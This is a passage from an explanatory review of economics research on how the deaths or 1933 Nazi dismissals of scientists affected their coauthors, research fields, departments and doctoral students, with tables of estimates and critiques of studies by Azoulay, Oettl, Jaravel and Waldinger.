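Coauthors at the star's own institution did not lose more output than coauthors elsewhere. Their output fell by about 5%, compared with about 9% for distant coauthors, and the difference (coefficient +0.042, standard error 0.043) could easily be due to chance.

Azoulay and colleagues do not conclude from this that distance is irrelevant. Local coauthors lose both the star's ideas and an ally in competing for resources such as laboratory space, so their output should fall further than that of distant coauthors. But the institution may compensate them, for example by hiring a replacement, which would raise their output. The estimate combines these opposing effects. It also covers only people who had already published with the star, so it can't show whether working near a star helps someone who has never published with them.

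Career stage made a clearer difference. Coauthors early in their careers lost the most. The loss shrank steadily with career age and was indistinguishable from zero for those more than 25 years past their highest degree. The average coauthor was almost 24 years past their highest degree, so the 8% average combines large losses among younger faculty with small ones among senior faculty. Students might lose even more, but the data can't show it. Coauthors who had no other elite collaborator, about 28% of the sample, lost 15%. Members of the National Academy of Sciences and holders of comparable honours lost nothing.

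### Productive scientists and helpful ones

Oettl also used deaths to study which stars matter to their coauthors. He identified 360 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, removed those with common surnames or careers of more than 50 years, and found matches for 149 of the rest. He counted scientists as productive if they had ever been in the top 5% in a year for both citations and impact-weighted papers. He counted them as helpful if they had ever been in the top 20% for acknowledgements in *The Journal of Immunology*, which took only three mentions in 1995. The sample included 35 "all-stars", who were both productive and helpful, 17 "lone wolves", who were only productive, 28 "mavens", who were only helpful, and 69 people who were neither.

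| Scientist who died | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in coauthors' output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-star | −0.222 | 0.041 | −20% |
| Maven | −0.106 | 0.063 | −10% |
| Lone wolf | +0.116 | 0.055 | +12% |
| Neither | −0.032 | 0.047 | −3% |

Coauthors' output here means impact-weighted papers written without the scientist who died. For productive scientists as a group, coauthors' output fell 12% after the death, but the entire fall came from the deaths of those who were also helpful. Oettl suggests that the death of a "lone wolf", a productive but unhelpful scientist, may free up coauthors' time.

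The gain after a lone wolf's death should be treated with caution. It rests on 17 people, and when Oettl compared all four types in a single regression, the difference between the coauthors of lone wolves and those of ordinary scientists was not statistically significant. His standard errors also allow for correlation over time within each pair of coauthors, but unlike those of Azoulay and colleagues, they don't allow for the chance that all the coauthors of one scientist do well or badly together. Oettl's results are therefore probably less precise than they appear, especially for the smallest group.

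His finding that quality fell but quantity did not also needs a qualification, because raw paper counts fell by about 12% even after the deaths of scientists who were neither productive nor helpful. The deaths of helpful scientists did not add significantly to this decline, but they did have a larger effect on quality. Coauthors of all-stars later received 22% fewer citations than coauthors of ordinary scientists, and coauthors of mavens received 27% fewer.

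Oettl also divided the acknowledgements by type. The extra loss was 15% when the person who died had often given critique and advice, 14% for help with tests and tools, 10% for materials and 4% for routine technical work. The 4% figure was not statistically significant, and the 14% figure was only weakly significant. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the four types with confidence.

Authors also thank people who have power over them, so acknowledgements might measure gatekeeping instead of help. When Oettl excluded the coauthors' papers in *The Journal of Immunology*, where a well-connected immunologist's influence might have counted most, the extra loss from an all-star's death fell from 16% to 13%. Leaving out everyone who had served as an editor there changed almost nothing, but only about four of the scientists who died had been editors. The lone wolves provide a better argument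 against gatekeeping, because their prestige would have impressed editors and reviewers, yet their coauthors lost nothing when they died.

One of his checks suggests that control over resources matters too. In the life sciences, the last author on a paper is usually the head of the laboratory. Among scientists who were neither productive nor helpful, a 24-percentage-point higher share of last-author papers went with an additional 12.5% fall in coauthors' output after the scientist's death. The losses from the deaths of all-stars and mavens remained after he adjusted for last authorship.

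### Inventors who lose a partner

Neither study shows whether the death of an ordinary collaborator would do similar damage outside universities. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. It compared 14,150 of their surviving co-inventors with 13,350 co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors' citation-weighted patents were 15% lower than they would otherwise have been, and their earnings were 4% lower.

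Most of the inventors who died were not stars. They had applied for an average of 2.5 patents, while their surviving partners had applied for about 12. This gap arises partly because prolific inventors have more partners and so are more likely to lose one, but it means the typical survivor did not lose a more accomplished colleague. Jaravel and colleagues found that the deaths of unusually successful inventors had important effects on others, but these deaths did not account for the average effect.

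They attribute the loss to team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge that are useful only within one partnership. To test this, they estimated how the deaths affected inventors at the same firm who had never patented with the person who died, and the partners of that person's partners. They concluded that neither disruption at the firm nor wider effects through the network could explain the loss. The loss was larger when the two inventors had worked together intensively, and much smaller when the researchers left out joint patents. The results also suggested that a partnership becomes more valuable with time because people learn to work together over several projects. If two people had just been a good match from the start, the partnership's value would have stayed constant.

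Evidence from bankruptcies also provides some support. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. But bankruptcy disrupts much more than teams, and the inventors who moved together may be the ones who already worked best together.

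### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Who died | Output of surviving partners | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | Elite life scientists | Impact-weighted papers | −8% |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Elite life scientists | Same, without joint papers | −5% |
| Oettl | Productive immunologists | Same, without joint papers | −12% |
| Oettl | Helpful immunologists | Same, without joint papers | −19% |
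| Jaravel and colleagues | Inventors aged 60 or under | Citation-weighted patents | −15% after 8 years |

Oettl considers his 12% for productive scientists close to the 8% that Azoulay and colleagues found, but only their figure includes joint papers. Without those papers, their figure is 5%, less than half of his.

The difference may come from who and what he counted. He included coauthors with as few as three immunology papers in their careers, so his sample probably had more junior people than a sample of medical school faculty, and Azoulay and colleagues found the largest losses among junior faculty. He also counted only papers in 136 immunology journals. A coauthor who switched to another field after the death would appear less productive, even if their total output stayed the same.

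Timing explains part of the gap with the inventors. The 15% is the loss in the eighth year after the death, while the 8% is an average over all the years after it, including the first few, when the loss was still small. The inventors' loss also came mainly from joint patents, whereas more than half of the life scientists' loss remained after the researchers excluded joint papers.

Jaravel and colleagues found that close partners lose more than others, while Azoulay and colleagues found no clear difference. The results may differ because members of industrial teams invent together, whereas academics with separate laboratories can use a shared idea on their own. But the estimate for close academic collaborators is so imprecise that it doesn't rule out an extra loss of up to 15%, so the two groups may not differ.

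A loss of 5% is small for one person, but a star had 47 faculty coauthors on average. Together they would lose as much output each year as two or three of them normally produce, even without counting papers written with the star. Science as a whole may lose less if outsiders take up the topic after the star dies.

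## What happens to a research field when its star dies

In the life sciences, outsiders do take up the topic. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed the topics that 452 elite life scientists were working on when they died. After a death, the star's collaborators published about a fifth less on those topics than they otherwise would have, while scientists who had never published with the star published 8.6% more. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it.

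### Drawing a field around a star's papers

The stars came from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists. They died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still publishing or holding grants. Unlike the earlier study of coauthors, this one included deaths that colleagues could anticipate. At least 229 of the stars died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly.

To identify each star's subfields, the researchers took the papers from the star's last five years on which the star was last author. For each paper, they ran PubMed's search for related articles, which compares subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts but ignores citations and coauthorship. They treated each resulting set of papers as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his final five years, so his work yields 12 subfields. One starts from a 1998 paper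 in *Science* on how yeast forms spores and contains 72 related papers. Across all the stars there are 3,076 subfields, and they are narrow enough that half of the pairs belonging to the same star have no paper in common.

The researchers then looked for control papers in the same journal and year, with a similar number of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star at a similar career stage. One match for the yeast paper was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. They drew 31,142 control subfields around these papers in the same way and assigned each one the death year of the matched star who had died.

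The control subfields matter because the search method makes every subfield rise and fall. Related papers cluster around the date of the search's starting paper, so activity peaks about two years before the death and then declines, even in subfields whose star survives. An 8.6% rise therefore means outsiders' output fell more slowly than in the control subfields, not that it grew.

### Who publishes less and who publishes more

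The researchers counted a paper as the work of collaborators if at least one author they could identify had ever published with the star. They left out the star's own papers, so that the star's absence would not itself show up as a decline.

| Papers in the subfield by | Coefficient | Standard error | Change after the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | −0.232 | 0.057 | −20.7% |
| Non-collaborators | +0.082 | 0.029 | +8.6% |
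| Everyone except the star | +0.051 | 0.029 | +5.2% |

The 5.2% rise for both groups together is not quite statistically significant. Grants followed the same pattern, with about 23% fewer NIH awards supporting the collaborators' papers and 12% more supporting the others'. The changes in publishing grew over the ten years plotted.

The collaborators' 20.7% decline is much larger than the 5 to 8% loss in coauthors' total output. The two studies used different samples and measures, but one likely reason for the gap is that collaborators moved some of their work to other topics.

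After a star's death, newcomers to the star's subfields published more there, rather than the star's direct competitors. The longer working paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015, revised 2018), sorts non-collaborators by how much of their past work lay in those subfields. Those who had never published there contributed 12% more papers after the death, while those with more than about 6% of their past papers there contributed no more than before. This fits Planck's remark only partly, because most of the newcomers were already scientists with publications on other topics.

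### What the newcomers write

The extra papers were cited unusually often. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% of biomedical papers from the same year rose by 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%. The number in the bottom three quarters did not detectably change.

The newcomers also drew on different literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited at least some of its earlier work did not rise. Papers that did not cite the star increased by 16%, compared with 8% for papers that did. The newcomers still worked on the subfield's central questions, since the increase was larger among papers that closely resembled the star's own than among more distant ones.

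They did not overturn the field either. In the working paper, Azoulay and colleagues used an index of disruption, which is high when later papers cite an article but not the sources it built on. Output rose most among moderately disruptive papers and did not rise among the most disruptive ones.

### Sudden and expected deaths

The 8.6% rise in non-collaborators' output depends heavily on deaths that people could foresee. Output rose by 13.7% after expected deaths but only 2.6% after sudden ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This weakens the result, because a star who is dying slowly can choose successors, and other scientists can start to reposition themselves before the death.

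The result for highly cited papers holds up better. Outsiders' output of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 36% after sudden deaths and 40% after expected ones. So after a sudden death, outsiders wrote more papers that became highly cited, but they may not have written more papers overall.

The size of the increase also depends on the method. When the researchers used one control subfield for each star's subfield instead of about ten, the increase was 5% and not statistically significant. When they combined all of a star's subfields into one, the increase was 28%, while the collaborators' decline shrank to 11% and was no longer significant. These combined results agree with the main ones much more in direction than in size, though the published article calls them quite similar.

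### Were outsiders blocked or discouraged?

A star could keep rivals out by rejecting their grant applications and papers. Azoulay and colleagues think this cannot explain the results, because only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and three had been journal editors. The earlier study found a larger share of panel members among its stars, so the two studies apparently measured membership differently, but the numbers are small in both.

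These counts miss the influence of stars who review papers for journals they do not edit. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of Piero Anversa, whose group claimed that stem cells could regenerate heart muscle. He reviewed hundreds of papers for the journal *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else at the time, and he and his collaborators also held editorial and NIH posts. Other laboratories could not reproduce the group's early findings, and journals retracted more than 30 related papers. The case shows how much reviewing one star can do, though it does not show that he kept anyone out.

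Azoulay and colleagues prefer deterrence as the explanation. An outsider who expects to lose an argument with the leader of a field, or to get little attention beside that leader, may choose another topic even if the leader does nothing to keep outsiders away. If so, outsiders should respond more to the death of a more eminent star. To test this, the researchers split the subfields at the median of several measures of the star's eminence. They then looked only at the more-cited stars and asked whether close-knit or powerful insiders still kept outsiders away after the star's death.

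| Measure | Rise in non-collaborators' papers, lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| **All stars** | | |
| Star's publications | 6% | 12% |
| Star's citations | 4% | 13% |
| Star's NIH funding | 1% | 18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | 7% | 13% |
| **More-cited stars only** | | |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | 22% | 7% |
| References to work within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
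| Tendency of coauthors to work with one another | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators on NIH review panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

All four measures of eminence show the same pattern, though the margins of error overlap in each comparison. Deterrence would produce this pattern, but competition for grants might too. The gap is widest when eminence is measured by funding, and when a heavily funded star dies, outsiders could win grants the star would have competed for. The rise in outsiders' NIH awards fits either explanation.

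The evidence that insiders keep outsiders out is weaker. Outsiders entered less where the field was more coherent, by all three measures, but the differences were not statistically significant. They also entered less where the star's collaborators had more influence over journals and funding, which suggests that collaborators can still block entry after the star dies. But the researchers warn that these comparisons show only correlations, since fields with powerful insiders also differ in other ways. Among less-cited stars, two of the six patterns reversed, and outsiders entered more where papers in the field mostly cited each other and where more of the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels. The claim about insiders therefore applies, at most, to the fields of very eminent stars.

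### A tally of gains and losses

A star can help collaborators and still reduce what other people publish on the topic. Suppose people other than the star write 100 papers a year in a set of subfields. Collaborators wrote about 11% of such papers at the time of the death, so they write 11 and outsiders write 89. The table applies the estimated changes to these numbers and adds the star's own papers, which the estimates leave out. The star was an author on about 15% of the papers in a subfield on average, or about 18 papers here.

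| Papers per year | With the star | Without the star | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | 11.0 | 8.7 | −2.3 |
| Outsiders | 89.0 | 96.7 | +7.7 |
| Everyone except the star | 100.0 | 105.4 | +5.4 |
| The star | 18 | 0 | −18 |
| All papers | 118 | 105 | −13 |

A study of coauthors alone would produce only the first row, which suggests that the star was good for other people's output. The second row shows a larger effect in the opposite direction. Outsiders so outnumber collaborators that a small percentage change among them is enough to outweigh a big one among collaborators.

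The last two rows are rougher because they assume that the stars would have kept writing the same share of the papers, when many would have slowed down or changed topic. Even so, the subfields probably produced fewer papers in total after their stars died, despite the arrival of outsiders.

The tally also leaves out what the outsiders would have written had the star lived. If they would have written 7.7 papers on other topics instead, the star's presence redirected their work without reducing it. To look for evidence of this, the researchers tracked the total output of non-collaborators who had already published in the subfields. It changed by 0.3%, and they conclude that new papers on the star's topics at least partly replaced papers on other topics.

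That conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −11% to +13%, so a sizeable increase is still possible. The test also omits newcomers, who account for most of the growth. The researchers had to exclude them because a newcomer would enter the sample only by responding to the death, which would bias the comparison.

### Whether the field was better off

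The newcomers' papers were more highly cited, which suggests that they improved the subfields, but citations measure scientific value imperfectly. Nobody measured what happened to the topics the newcomers left, or what the star would have discovered with more time. The comparison also covers only the end of a star's career. A star may have created the field that outsiders later found hard to enter, and Azoulay and colleagues think stars' net contribution over a lifetime is probably positive.

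"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" also suggests that some gatekeeping may be useful. A young field may progress faster if its members share assumptions and methods, and the prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on.

In the working paper they had gone further, concluding that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". They suggested capping funding per laboratory and offering awards to encourage senior scientists to wind down their work. The published article drops this conclusion and makes no policy recommendations. The caution seems right, because the increase came mainly from the fields of stars who died before the age of 61, where it was 11%, compared with about 1% in the fields of older stars. If the problem were elderly scientists who would not step aside, the older stars' fields should have gained more. The increase was also at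 least as large in subfields where the star had been drawing on newer work than other authors, so the stars who deterred outsiders were not simply out of date.

Kang and colleagues offer a different reason to worry about dominant stars. They traced citations to 28,504 of the subfields that Azoulay and colleagues defined. Subfields in which stars wrote a larger share of the papers were more likely to suffer a sudden collapse in citations. Kang and colleagues suggest that early findings by stars attract too much enthusiasm, which fades when others fail to extend the findings. This is only a correlation, and stars may be drawn to fast-moving topics that would have boomed and collapsed without them.

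The results may also be specific to the life sciences, where most researchers work in small, fairly independent groups. In fields that depend on expensive shared equipment, insiders who control access to it may be better placed to succeed the star. Where people mostly work alone, outsiders may face fewer barriers even before a star dies.

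## The 1933 dismissals and the professors who stayed

The studies of stars' deaths followed coauthors and research fields, so they don't show how a loss affects colleagues in the same department. In 1933 the Nazi government drove about one in seven physicists, chemists and mathematicians out of Germany's universities. Waldinger followed the colleagues who stayed and found no fall in their output, even in departments that had lost their best people. But the departments did worse for decades, mainly because they could no longer recruit as well.

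### The law and the scientists it removed

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazi Party took power, the government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most German professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to other university staff. The government could now dismiss anyone who had a Jewish parent or grandparent, even if they were Christian, and anyone whose past politics it distrusted, such as members of the Communist Party.

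The law exempted people of Jewish descent who had been civil servants since 1 August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Some of those exempted resigned anyway, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber, and the government abolished the exemptions in 1935. Waldinger cites a 1937 count of 1,111 dismissals by the end of 1934, about 15% of all university researchers. At the time, about 0.7% of the German population was Jewish.

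| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists at the start of 1933 | 287 | 466 | 224 |
| Dismissed in 1933 and 1934 | 39 (13.6%) | 61 (13.1%) | 41 (18.3%) |
| Their share of papers in top journals, 1925–1932 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Their share of citations to those papers | 39.4% | 19.0% | 46.8% |

The dismissed physicists and mathematicians had far more citations than their colleagues. They included the physicists Max Born and Eugene Wigner and the mathematicians John von Neumann and Richard Courant. The dismissed chemists were closer to the average. Most of the dismissed scientists left Germany at once, and the largest group eventually settled in the United States. Most of the few who remained died in concentration camps or killed themselves. Joint work between the dismissed scientists and their former colleagues almost ceased, so the colleagues who kept their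 posts lost these collaborators nearly as abruptly as if they had died.

### An uneven loss

Some departments lost more than half their scientists and others lost nobody, even within the same university. The table shows how many of the scientists present at the start of 1933 lost their posts in 1933 or 1934.

| University | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Göttingen | 9 of 21 | 0 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
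| Berlin | 8 of 38 | 15 of 45 | 5 of 13 |
| Munich | 3 of 12 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 9 |
| Freiburg | 0 of 8 | 3 of 15 | 1 of 9 |
| Tübingen | 0 of 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

This variation makes the dismissals useful as a natural experiment, because anything that affected all of German science equally, such as a decline in its journals, cannot explain differences between departments. Departments also differed in the quality of the scientists they lost. Göttingen's physicists lost better-than-average colleagues, whereas Munich's lost three whose departure raised the department's average quality. This lets researchers separate the effect of having worse colleagues from the effect of having fewer.

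Larger and better departments lost more people, so Waldinger compared changes in each scientist's output, not levels.

### Measuring the quality of colleagues

Waldinger used published lecture lists to find every physicist, chemist and mathematician entitled to teach at the 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. He counted their articles in leading journals, then weighted each article by the citations it received over the next 50 years. A scientist whose two 1932 articles later drew 5 and 7 citations scores 12 for that year.

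A scientist's peer quality is the average score of the other people in the department. In a department of three people who score 10, 15 and 20 a year, the first has a peer quality of 17.5. Waldinger averaged each person's score over the whole period, so peer quality changes only when someone joins or leaves, and not when a colleague has a good year. His main equation is

papers_idt = β₁ + β₂·quality_d,t−1 + β₃·number_d,t−1 + age_idt + year_t + department_d + person_i + e_idt

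Here papers_idt is the number of papers by scientist *i* in department *d* in year *t*. β₂ is the effect of one more point of peer quality, and β₃ is the effect of one more colleague. Peer quality and the number of colleagues are measured a year earlier, because influence takes time to show up in published papers. The next four terms control for age, year, lasting differences between departments and lasting differences between people.

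Because of sorting, Waldinger could not estimate this equation from all the changes in scientists' colleagues. He needed two instrumental variables, and he took both from the dismissals. The first is the number of colleagues the government dismissed, which predicts the size of the department. The second is the fall in average quality that the dismissals caused, which predicts peer quality. Suppose the four members of a department score 18, 8, 7 and 3, an average of 9. If the government dismisses the member who scores 18, the other three average 6, so the fall is 3. If it dismisses the member who scores 3, the average rises to 11, and Waldinger sets the fall to zero.

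The losses lasted because the states did not want to pay both a successor's salary and the dismissed professor's pension. In November 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 professorial chairs were empty, when retirements would normally leave two or three vacant.

### No detectable loss from worse colleagues

Waldinger concluded in a 2012 article that even very high-quality scientists did not affect the output of their local colleagues. The June 2009 working paper gives the following estimates.

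| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per scientist per year | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Change from one more point of peer quality | −0.059 | −0.011 | −0.017 |
| 95% confidence interval, approximate | −0.15 to 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.017 | −0.07 to 0.035 |

All three estimates are slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, whereas they should be positive if good colleagues help. An average physics department lost one point of peer quality when an average Nobel laureate left. In a department of 13 people, the average would fall from 5.1 points to 4.1 after the loss of someone who scored 17.2. The upper limit in physics is 0.03 papers, so this method rules out a loss of more than about 6% of each remaining physicist's output.

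Waldinger also related output directly to the dismissals, which put a much tighter limit on the possible harm to those who stayed. In physics, losing a Nobel laureate could have reduced each remaining scientist's output by at most 0.0017 papers a year, or 0.3%. The limit was 0.05 papers (3%) in chemistry and 0.054 papers (16%) for the loss of a top-20 mathematician, so the mathematics result doesn't rule out a serious drop in output.

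The physics figure is less precise than it looks. The interval runs from a loss of 0.0017 papers to a gain of 0.062, and its lower limit is so close to zero only because the remaining physicists appeared to publish more after losing good colleagues. If the estimate had been zero with the same margin of error, Waldinger could have ruled out only losses above about 6%. The calculation also covers only the fall in average quality, but a department that loses a laureate has one fewer member too. For each physicist dismissed, the others published an estimated 0.025 fewer papers a year. Combining this loss with the apparent gain of 0.030 gives a net effect close to zero, but the margin of error for that total is uncertain.

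The evidence on the number of colleagues is generally weaker. The estimated effect of each dismissal was negative in all three subjects, but usually too small to distinguish from zero. In one model, designed for counts of papers, each dismissal in mathematics was associated with a statistically significant drop of about 16% in papers by those who remained. Waldinger gives this result little emphasis, and the corresponding estimate for citation-weighted papers was not significant. The result could be due to chance, given the many estimates, but the evidence against any local effect is still weaker in mathematics than in the other two subjects.

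### Closer colleagues and younger ones

A theoretical physicist may learn little from an experimentalist in the next office, so Waldinger repeated the analysis with peers defined by specialty. The average specialty within a department had 3.5 members. He again found no effect and could rule out gains above 0.03 papers per point of peer quality in physics and 0.007 in chemistry. For mathematicians, many of whom worked in several specialties, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.

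This differs from the French economics departments, where colleagues in the same field raised one another's output. One possible reason is that Waldinger's specialties were broad. Almost half of all physicists counted as experimental physicists, and two of them could work on topics with little in common. Waldinger replies that narrower specialties would leave very few people in each group. That is true, but even the members of a small group may not work on similar topics.

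Scientists under 50 were no more affected by the dismissals than older ones. This comparison doesn't show how beginners are affected, because everyone in the data already had the right to teach and the average age in 1933 was about 50. Waldinger also found no effects confined to the strongest or weakest scientists, though so few top scientists remained that the estimates for them are very imprecise.

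### Could something have hidden a loss?

The output of the professors who stayed did not fall. Extra teaching, distress and disruption cannot explain this, because they would all have reduced output. A more serious worry is that the dismissals may also have had some benefit that made up for the loss of good colleagues.

One possible explanation is that ambitious colleagues may have worked harder to win the chairs the dismissals left vacant. Waldinger found that scientists in the affected departments were no more likely than others to be promoted, which makes this explanation less likely, although a vacant chair could still have motivated people who never got it.

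Political favour could also distort the comparison, because the regime might have rewarded the affected departments if they had more committed Nazis. Most university researchers eventually joined the party, so membership is a poor measure of commitment. Waldinger instead used a public declaration of support for Hitler that 839 professors signed in November 1933. He found no relation between signing it and dismissals in the signer's department.

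He could check only whether a person had a research grant, not how much it was worth, and only for the academic years 1928/29 and 1937/38. The dismissals made no difference to the chance of having a grant in chemistry or mathematics. In physics, a one-point fall in peer quality reduced that chance by about 7 percentage points, so extra funding cannot have masked a loss in physics.

Some scientists may also have taken over the laboratories of dismissed colleagues. But mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who did not need laboratories, also showed no clear loss from the decline in the quality of their colleagues. The evidence for the physicists is weak because it covers only 50 theorists. Finally, Waldinger repeated the analysis as if the dismissals had happened in 1930 and found no sign that the affected departments had already been following a different trend.

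A gap in the publication data is harder to dismiss. The database omits *Zeitschrift für Physik* after 1927, so Waldinger left the journal out, although it was one of the world's leading physics journals and printed about 700 papers in 1930. Werner Heisenberg published his uncertainty principle there, which Waldinger uses as an example of how quickly conversations between physicists turned into papers. The omission does not necessarily bias the comparison between departments, but it excludes many physicists' best work.

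### Coauthors lost more than colleagues

Waldinger's February 2009 discussion paper and the June version both report that scientists who lost a coauthor of average quality became less productive, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers to test for this effect, and only one of those who stayed had lost a coauthor. The abstract of the 2012 article reports only the results for local colleagues.

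The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4% to 22% in physics and 9% to 24% in chemistry. But these percentages reflect only the quality of the lost coauthor. The June paper by Waldinger also estimates the effect of the number of coauthors lost. In physics, that estimate is a gain of 8.4 citations a year per coauthor lost, with a standard error of 8.6, while the average physicist's yearly total was only about 5. Taken at face value, the two estimates together imply that losing an average coauthor helped a physicist. That is hard to believe, and the data can neither confirm it nor rule it out. There is stronger evidence that losing a better coauthor did more harm than losing a weaker one.

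The decline also appeared in papers written without the dismissed coauthor, so missing joint papers do not fully explain it. It occurred only among scientists who had recently worked with that coauthor, and physicists who had lost a highly productive coauthor recovered after some years. Among American life scientists, Azoulay and colleagues found lasting declines that were not clearly larger for recent coauthors. A temporary decline limited to recent coauthors looks more like the loss of a collaborator's skills than of a source of ideas.

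Borjas and Doran, writing for VoxEU, report a similar contrast among mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union. Losing local colleagues made little difference to their output. Those with very high-quality coauthors published 8% less for every 10% of their collaborators who emigrated, while a 10 percentage point increase in the emigration rate of intellectual competitors was associated with about 7% more papers. The German estimates do not separate the effect of losing competitors from that of losing helpful colleagues, so reduced competition could have offset a loss of useful advice.

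### Why the departments declined anyway

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that departments lost much more than the work of the people they expelled, even if those who stayed were as productive as before. He followed science departments in Germany and Austria until 1980 and compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings in the Second World War.

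Luck largely determined which departments the bombs hit. British aircraft flew mostly at night, and only about 20% of the bombers got within five miles of their destination. A raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities.

| | Dismissal of scientists | Bombing of buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-run effect of losing 10% | −0.2 standard deviations | −0.05 standard deviations |
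| Long-run effect | Output still lower in 1980 | Output higher by 1970 |
| Estimated loss of papers in top journals | 9,576 (33.5%), 1933–1980 | 1,028 (5.7%), 1944–1980 |

A standard deviation here measures how much output typically varies. Losing a tenth of the scientists initially reduced output four times as much as losing a tenth of the buildings. The bombed departments may have recovered so well because they rebuilt with better facilities.

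The dismissed scientists published 1,181 papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980, about an eighth of the number their former departments lost. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger attributes the lasting decline to weaker recruitment, since the scientists who stayed did not become less productive. Later recruits also mattered most in the evolutionary biology departments that Agrawal and colleagues studied. Losing a scientist in the top 5% reduced a German department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 for an average scientist.

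The estimate of 9,576 papers may overstate what German science as a whole lost. Some of the good young scientists who avoided Göttingen after 1933 presumably joined German departments that had lost nobody, and those departments are the comparison group. The estimate also depends on the assumption that, without the dismissals, the two groups of departments would have followed the same path for almost half a century.

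The cause of the losses may matter too. The comparison controls for whatever repelled recruits from Germany in general, but some may have avoided the departments where the purge had been worst. If so, an ordinary death or resignation would do less harm to later hiring, because it would not give the department a reputation for expelling people.

### From the 1930s to present-day research

Buildings may matter more today, because research equipment was cheap in the period Waldinger studied. After a severe air raid, the University of Cologne claimed only about $300,000 in damages, at 2011 prices, for its Chemical Institute. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, reports that when scientists lost specialized equipment in recent fires, explosions and floods at research institutions, their output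 fell substantially and persistently. The bombing results therefore cannot show that a modern laboratory would recover as easily.

Waldinger argues that his results on colleagues apply today, because German scientists in the 1920s already published in refereed journals, attended conferences and moved often between universities. They also kept in touch by letter. In the summer of 1922 Niels Bohr lectured at Göttingen for two weeks, and quantum physicists came from across Germany and abroad to hear him. If scientists could get ideas so easily from other cities, colleagues in their own building would have mattered less. Waldinger expects local effects to be even weaker now that travel and communication are cheaper.

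He allows that a researcher's university may still matter. Output differed between universities in ways that the quality and number of colleagues did not explain, and he suggests that laboratories, seminars and students may be responsible.

Waldinger's argument about the present is persuasive for the exchange of ideas but less so for shared work. Only about 4% of physics papers and 5% of chemistry papers had coauthors who both held faculty posts at the same university, so the dismissals could not interrupt much local collaboration between professors. A departure could do more damage where several senior scientists depend on one another's equipment and skills every day. Although 76% of chemistry papers had more than one author, many of the coauthors were assistants or doctoral students, whom his data leave out.

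## The 1933 dismissals and doctoral students

After the Nazi government dismissed mathematicians in 1933, their students fared much worse than their remaining colleagues. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed everyone who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Students whose departments lost good professors were less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals and less likely to become professors themselves.

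### 690 students in 33 departments

Renate Tobies had compiled the students' biographies from university archives for the German Mathematical Association. The typical student took courses for four or five years, worked on a dissertation for about three, and finished at 27. About half also qualified as school teachers, the usual career for mathematics students. Waldinger measured only academic success, so a student who spent a career teaching school and published nothing is recorded as having no citations.

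The 41 dismissals in mathematics included 10 of Göttingen's 17 professors and 5 of the University of Berlin's 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. In 1934 the education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics there was doing, and Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more". Hardly any of the dismissed professors could go on supervising, because most had emigrated and the few who stayed could not use university resources.

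Waldinger scored professors by citations, as in his study of colleagues, but used only their articles from 1925 to 1932. A mathematician with two articles in leading journals in those eight years, one with 10 citations and the other with 6, scores (10 + 6)/8 = 2. Faculty quality is the department's average score, so it rises when a professor with a below-average score leaves.

The dismissed mathematicians averaged 3.71 on this scale, and those who stayed averaged 0.93. But of the 18 departments that lost someone, only seven ended up with lower average quality. It fell by more than half at Göttingen and at the universities of Berlin and Breslau, and rose in ten other departments.

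### How the dismissals isolate faculty quality

The main equation is

outcome_idt = β₁ + β₂·quality_dt + β₃·(students/faculty)_dt + β₄·female_i + β₅·foreign_i + cohort_t + department_d + e_idt

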